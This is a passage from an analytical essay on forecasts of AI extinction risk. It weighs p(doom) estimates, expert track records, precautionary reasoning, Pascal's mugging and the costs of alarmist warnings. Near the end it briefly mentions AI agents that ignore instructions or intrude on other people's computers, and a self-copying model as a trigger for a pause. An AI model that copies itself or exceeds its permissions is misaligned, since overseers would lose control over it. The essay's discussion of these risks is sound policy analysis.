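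This applies to LeCun's near zero as much as to Yampolskiy's 99%. But it assumes the forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose two people both start from 1%, and each learns a different fact with a likelihood ratio of 11. Each will then forecast 10%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 10%. Someone who knew both facts would forecast 55%. An outlier may therefore know something the others don't, and the way to find out is to ask for reasons. After 18 years of public argument about AI risk, a famous pessimist is unlikely to have much private evidence about how superintelligence would behave, though a researcher inside an AI company may well have some about the latest models.

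### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but nobody has laws of that kind for AI. The third is subjective judgement, and they saw no reason to think anyone's judgement about this question is better than a guess. They added that a democratic government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who don't share a forecaster's intuitions.

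The tournament provides some support for them. The institute also asked members of the public about extinction. Their median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very rare events. In the comments on the institute's announcement, a staff member said that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since they were used to thinking about such numbers. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would make a huge difference. Both groups gave 0.004% for natural causes, which is some evidence for the staff member's view, since they could clearly go below 1% when they thought a risk deserved it. But nobody has yet repeated the test on experts or superforecasters.

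Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose true chance is 0.1%. If none of them happens, the evidence favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 15 to 1, and few forecasters have made 300 predictions of that kind.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is only partly fair, because the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights and knew much more about their rocket than anyone knows about superintelligence.

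Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers. He told Rodriguez and Harris that politicians who debate AI already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. On this view, the estimates of 3% and 0.38% are useful even if both are wrong, because written estimates with exact definitions let people say where they differ.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat the difference between 3% and 4% as meaningful. But their argument also undermines any confident low figure, so a minister could not use it to conclude that the danger is negligible. Some estimates are also less unreliable than others. The tournament's figures come with definitions, dates and written reasons, while most p(doom) figures in circulation have none of these.

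### The records of Yudkowsky and Pinker

When an estimate rests on judgement, people naturally ask how good the forecaster's judgement has been. Both sides ask this selectively, and the two most quoted men in the dispute each have a mixed record.

In 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's early predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, probably by 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. A few years later he thought that his own small organisation might build a superhuman AI around 2010. Neither happened. AI also became powerful without the repeated self-improvement he had stressed.

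Yudkowsky has done better on how capable AI would become. In late 2021 he gave more than a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by about 7 to 1. Even so, he had thought AI would probably not win gold. The result also can't be used to compare pessimists with sceptics, since Christiano is a pessimist himself.

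According to Alexander's open letter, Pinker has a poor record on language models. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots failed to infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander chose these examples during a quarrel, so they are filtered evidence. But Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated the models, so the selection is unlikely to be badly misleading.

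Pinker and Yudkowsky can't be scored properly, because most of these predictions had no probability attached. Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement is also vague, since its meaning depends on what one measures. But the kinds of mistakes they made can be compared. Pinker underestimated what AI would be able to do, while Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would gain its abilities and about imminent extinction from nanotechnology. His extinction forecast is closer to the one now in dispute, although he made it about 25 years ago about a different technology.

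These records justify giving less weight to Pinker's intuition when he says that AI will soon reach its limits, and to Yudkowsky's when he predicts how a technology will develop. They are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people, because a wrong guess about trophies or nanotechnology doesn't test either man's argument on that question. Pinker's case for safety depends on intelligence being separate from a drive to dominate, and Yudkowsky's case for danger depends on training failing to give an AI the intended goals.

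## Acting on a forecast that may be exaggerated

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether 0.38% or 10% is closer to the truth. They can agree on a precaution even if they disagree about the probability. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and they aren't usually called pessimists for it. Similarly, someone who acts alarmed about AI may think a catastrophe is unlikely.

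### The smoke detector principle

Suppose that missing a fire costs a household 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The alarm should then go off whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The general rule is to respond when:

probability of danger > cost of responding / cost of the harm if nobody responds

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses this rule to explain why anxiety, pain and nausea so often seem excessive. He imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. It would use 300 kilocalories to run away and lose 300,000 on average if attacked, so it should run from any noise with more than a 0.1% chance of being a predator. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 escapes will be unnecessary.

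The share of false alarms falls when louder noises are included, because those are more likely to come from lions. In other examples, Nesse keeps the 1,000-to-1 ratio of harms and uses a realistic mixture of noises. The share of alarms that are false is then 89% if one noise in ten means danger, and 50% if half of them do.

An impala that often runs when there is no lion may therefore have an accurate idea of how common lions are. Psychologists don't always distinguish the belief from the behaviour, and *The subtleties of error management* criticises a popular theory of useful biases for being vague about which of the two is biased. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a model and an experiment to separate them. When some mistakes were worse than others, people made more of the less serious mistakes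 to avoid the more serious ones, which doesn't require a distorted belief.

A history of false alarms about technology is thus weak evidence of bias if the people who raised them only wanted precautions. Paul Ehrlich can't be defended this way, because he predicted famines that he said nothing could prevent. A 0.1% chance of disaster can be enough to justify a warning, but it is far too low to justify predicting that the disaster will happen.

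Confusing how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an adviser privately thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance but tells a minister 20%, to be on the safe side. The minister then rightly weighs that 20% against the enormous stakes, not knowing that the adviser has already allowed for them. The minister may therefore choose a policy that would make sense if the chance were 20% but does more harm than good at 2%.

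The detector can also be faulty. Nesse thinks that people respond to a panic attack as if they had met a real predator, which makes another attack more likely. A community that treated each of its own warnings as new evidence of danger could frighten itself in a similar way, though this is only an analogy.

Nesse (*The smoke detector principle*, 2018) limits the principle to responses with small downsides. The simple formula also assumes that the response always prevents the damage. If the household's precaution had only a 1% chance of preventing it, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Even cheap precautions can add up to a large expense. Nesse suspects that cities lose more than they gain by banning parking beside fire hydrants, since the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suggests installing parking meters there and giving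 the money to the fire department.

### Precautions carry risks too

The philosopher Huw Price applies similar reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the extinction risk people should accept from AI.

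This is a good argument for investigating the danger, because investigation takes few resources. It works less well as a test for whether to permit AI, since nobody could show that any policy, including a ban, would keep the risk of catastrophe below one in 10 million.

Lawyers have argued about this problem for decades in debates over the precautionary principle. Under the mild version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998 as the Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

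The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation. But he says the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, not regulating and everything in between create some risk, so the principle forbids every option. He thinks people find it helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they mind a loss more than a missed gain, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. With AI, a robot uprising is easier to picture than a patient who dies because regulation delayed a drug by two years.

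Some rough arithmetic shows what a delay would have to achieve. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year costs 6 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 0.1%, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of the danger, which is a lot to expect from one year. For someone who says 10%, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. (This ignores future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay, and all of AI's other benefits, which would weaken it.)

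A delay could also increase the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead. Suppose a slowdown would lower the risk by one percentage point if every leading developer joined in, but raise it by two if only the careful ones did. It would then be worth trying only if the chance of everyone joining were above two-thirds. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% can therefore disagree about whether to slow down, because they may differ on how likely everyone is to join.

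The usual argument for delay is that people can end an unnecessary pause whenever they like but may be unable to recall a superintelligence. That difference is real, but a pause can also do lasting damage, because governments don't always give back the powers they take in an emergency. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state.

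Some people would avoid probabilities by using the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The essay *‘We simply do not know’* discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems sensible to take the second. Gardiner defends the rule only for realistic threats, when people have no reliable probabilities, find the worst outcome unacceptable and care little about the gains they would give up.

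AI doesn't meet the last condition very well, because preventing its worst outcomes could also prevent large improvements in health and wealth. A two-year delay would sacrifice much less than a permanent ban, so Gardiner's argument applies better to a delay. But if extinction remains possible under every policy, because someone might evade even a ban, all the options have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer one.

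### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes compare the case for AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, suggests that a billion-dollar political campaign for the original wager might be more honest.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, is a version of Pascal's wager without the religion. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. But if you give him a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of telling the truth, and he threatens 10³⁰ people, the expected number of deaths if you refuse is 10 billion. If you give him a lower chance, he can make up for it by threatening more people. Most people conclude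 that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

An advocate who uses trillions of future people to make a one-in-a-billion risk outweigh everything else argues much as the mugger does. Many AI-risk pessimists don't need that argument, because they estimate the risk at between 1% and 20%. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight, and no government would reorganise an industry to prevent that many. People routinely take precautions against probabilities much smaller than 1%. Nesse gives the example of seat belts, which are unnecessary on 999 trips out of 1,000.

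So a critic who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging is claiming that its probability is tiny, and needs an argument for that. Pessimists also need an argument for their figure, since the mugger could claim that his threat had a 10% chance of being true. It is useful to ask any advocate whether they would want the same policy if the probability were one in a billion, because if they would, their case doesn't depend on evidence about AI.

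Any one person's chance of making the difference may still be tiny. If 1,000 researchers together have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, each accounts for only about a 1 in 100,000 chance. That doesn't make their work a case of Pascal's mugging, just as voting isn't one even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to relax

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, refuses to argue about probabilities on the pessimists' terms. He writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do when it was new, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thinks that people who keep reasoning about the distant future grow gloomier, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how everything would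 hold together. This version of the bias charge concerns the method of forecasting more than the forecaster's motives.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Someone could list 100 things the aliens might do, such as studying us, selling us their religion or killing us all, but that wouldn't make the chance of their killing us 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding harmless ones to the list.

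He is right that ignorance doesn't justify a low number. In a LessWrong discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, one participant interprets Cowen more narrowly, as saying that uncertainty counts against any particular risk. Uncertainty does count against a detailed story, such as one in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030. But the claim that AI will somehow kill everyone covers many such stories, and their probabilities add up.

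Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty isn't much better. He would give a 50% chance to a statement he knew nothing about. The general form of this rule treats all the possibilities as equally likely, which *‘We simply do not know’* calls arbitrary. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is survival, but one third if someone divides survival into good and bad kinds.

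Cowen makes another argument, which Alexander doesn't address in his reply. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. A country that holds back, he argues, will have the upheaval without the benefits, and might also have to deal with a Chinese AI. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

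This argument assumes only that holding back would be worse, not that AI will be fine. But it depends on a forecast of what would happen if America slowed down, and Cowen says nobody can make forecasts of that kind. He also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If radical agnosticism is the right response to the pessimists' fears, it also applies to this prediction.

### What exaggerated warnings may cost

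Critics attribute several harms to apocalyptic warnings, and violence has the clearest cases. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, describes how a man threw a Molotov cocktail in April at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had earlier told a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had been a radical on the edge of the rationalist community and came to favour violence to stop AI.

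These cases show that fear of extinction can contribute to violence, but not how often it does. In a 2022 poll cited by Abrams, nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times, yet hardly any of them attack anyone. An accurate warning could also inspire an attacker. The cases are therefore a good reason to state probabilities exactly and condemn violence, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about a real 10% risk.

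Exaggerated warnings could plausibly make forecasters less credible, though the evidence for this is less direct. Nesse notes that animals respond less to a signal of danger when no harm follows it. Some people already respond to AI warnings this way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes the complaint that safety advocates panicked about one size of model and then about the next size up, and that both proved safe. But Coxon's warning still got worldwide attention in September, so people are still listening to the pessimists.

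There is even less evidence about despair. In the trailer for a recent documentary, a speaker mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school. This is evidence that some people hold that belief, but it doesn't show how the belief affects them. They might give up, or they might work harder, as Norem and Cantor's anxious students did. Even someone who accepts Hubinger's figure should probably keep paying into a pension, since survival would still be much more likely than not.

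The most ambitious accusation is that the alarm made the danger worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that pessimists who announced that human-level AI was imminent gave the companies free publicity and helped convince Washington that language models were vital to the nation. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, was so aggressive toward Anthropic when it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human supervision. OpenAI then signed a contract instead.

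Marcus offers an interpretation of events, with no data. Altman gave it some support in 2023 when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the field, partly by getting people interested in it, though he may have been teasing. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had attracted the investment. Marcus's complaint is also mostly about claims that powerful AI is near, which the industry's optimists make at least as loudly. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

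### What to do at 1% and at 10%

Some measures are worth taking at almost any probability. *‘We simply do not know’* describes breakeven analysis, in which regulators ask how large the benefits must be to cover the costs. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits, regulators should adopt it even if they can't say which figure is more likely.

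Several AI precautions probably pass this test even if the risk of extinction is zero. Companies need to keep their agents out of other people's computers, and hospitals need to fix flaws in their software sooner. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against human terrorists as well as AI. Alignment research has commercial value, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product.

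Unlike ordinary safety measures, the worldwide ban on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want would require governments to inspect data centres everywhere and be ready to act against countries that refused. That might start a war or create a government with dangerous powers. In an invented example, ordinary safety measures remove a tenth of the risk from AI and add no new risk, while a ban removes half but adds a two-percentage-point risk of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes.

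| Risk if nobody acts | Total risk with safety measures | Total risk with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 2.05% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 50% | 45% | 27% |

Someone who trusts Hubinger's 10% should prefer the ban, but someone who suspects that bias has inflated it from 2% should reject the ban and keep the safety measures. The ban's side effects matter as much as the forecast. If the ban added only 0.2 points of risk, anyone whose estimate was above 0.5% should prefer it.

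People who disagree about a pause could still prepare for one. They could work out how to verify that every company had stopped, and agree in advance which discoveries would trigger a pause. One such discovery could be a self-copying model, which the sceptics said in 2023 would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If they meant the risk of extinction, a one-year delay would then have to remove 7.5% of it, rather than 75%, to save as many lives as it lost.
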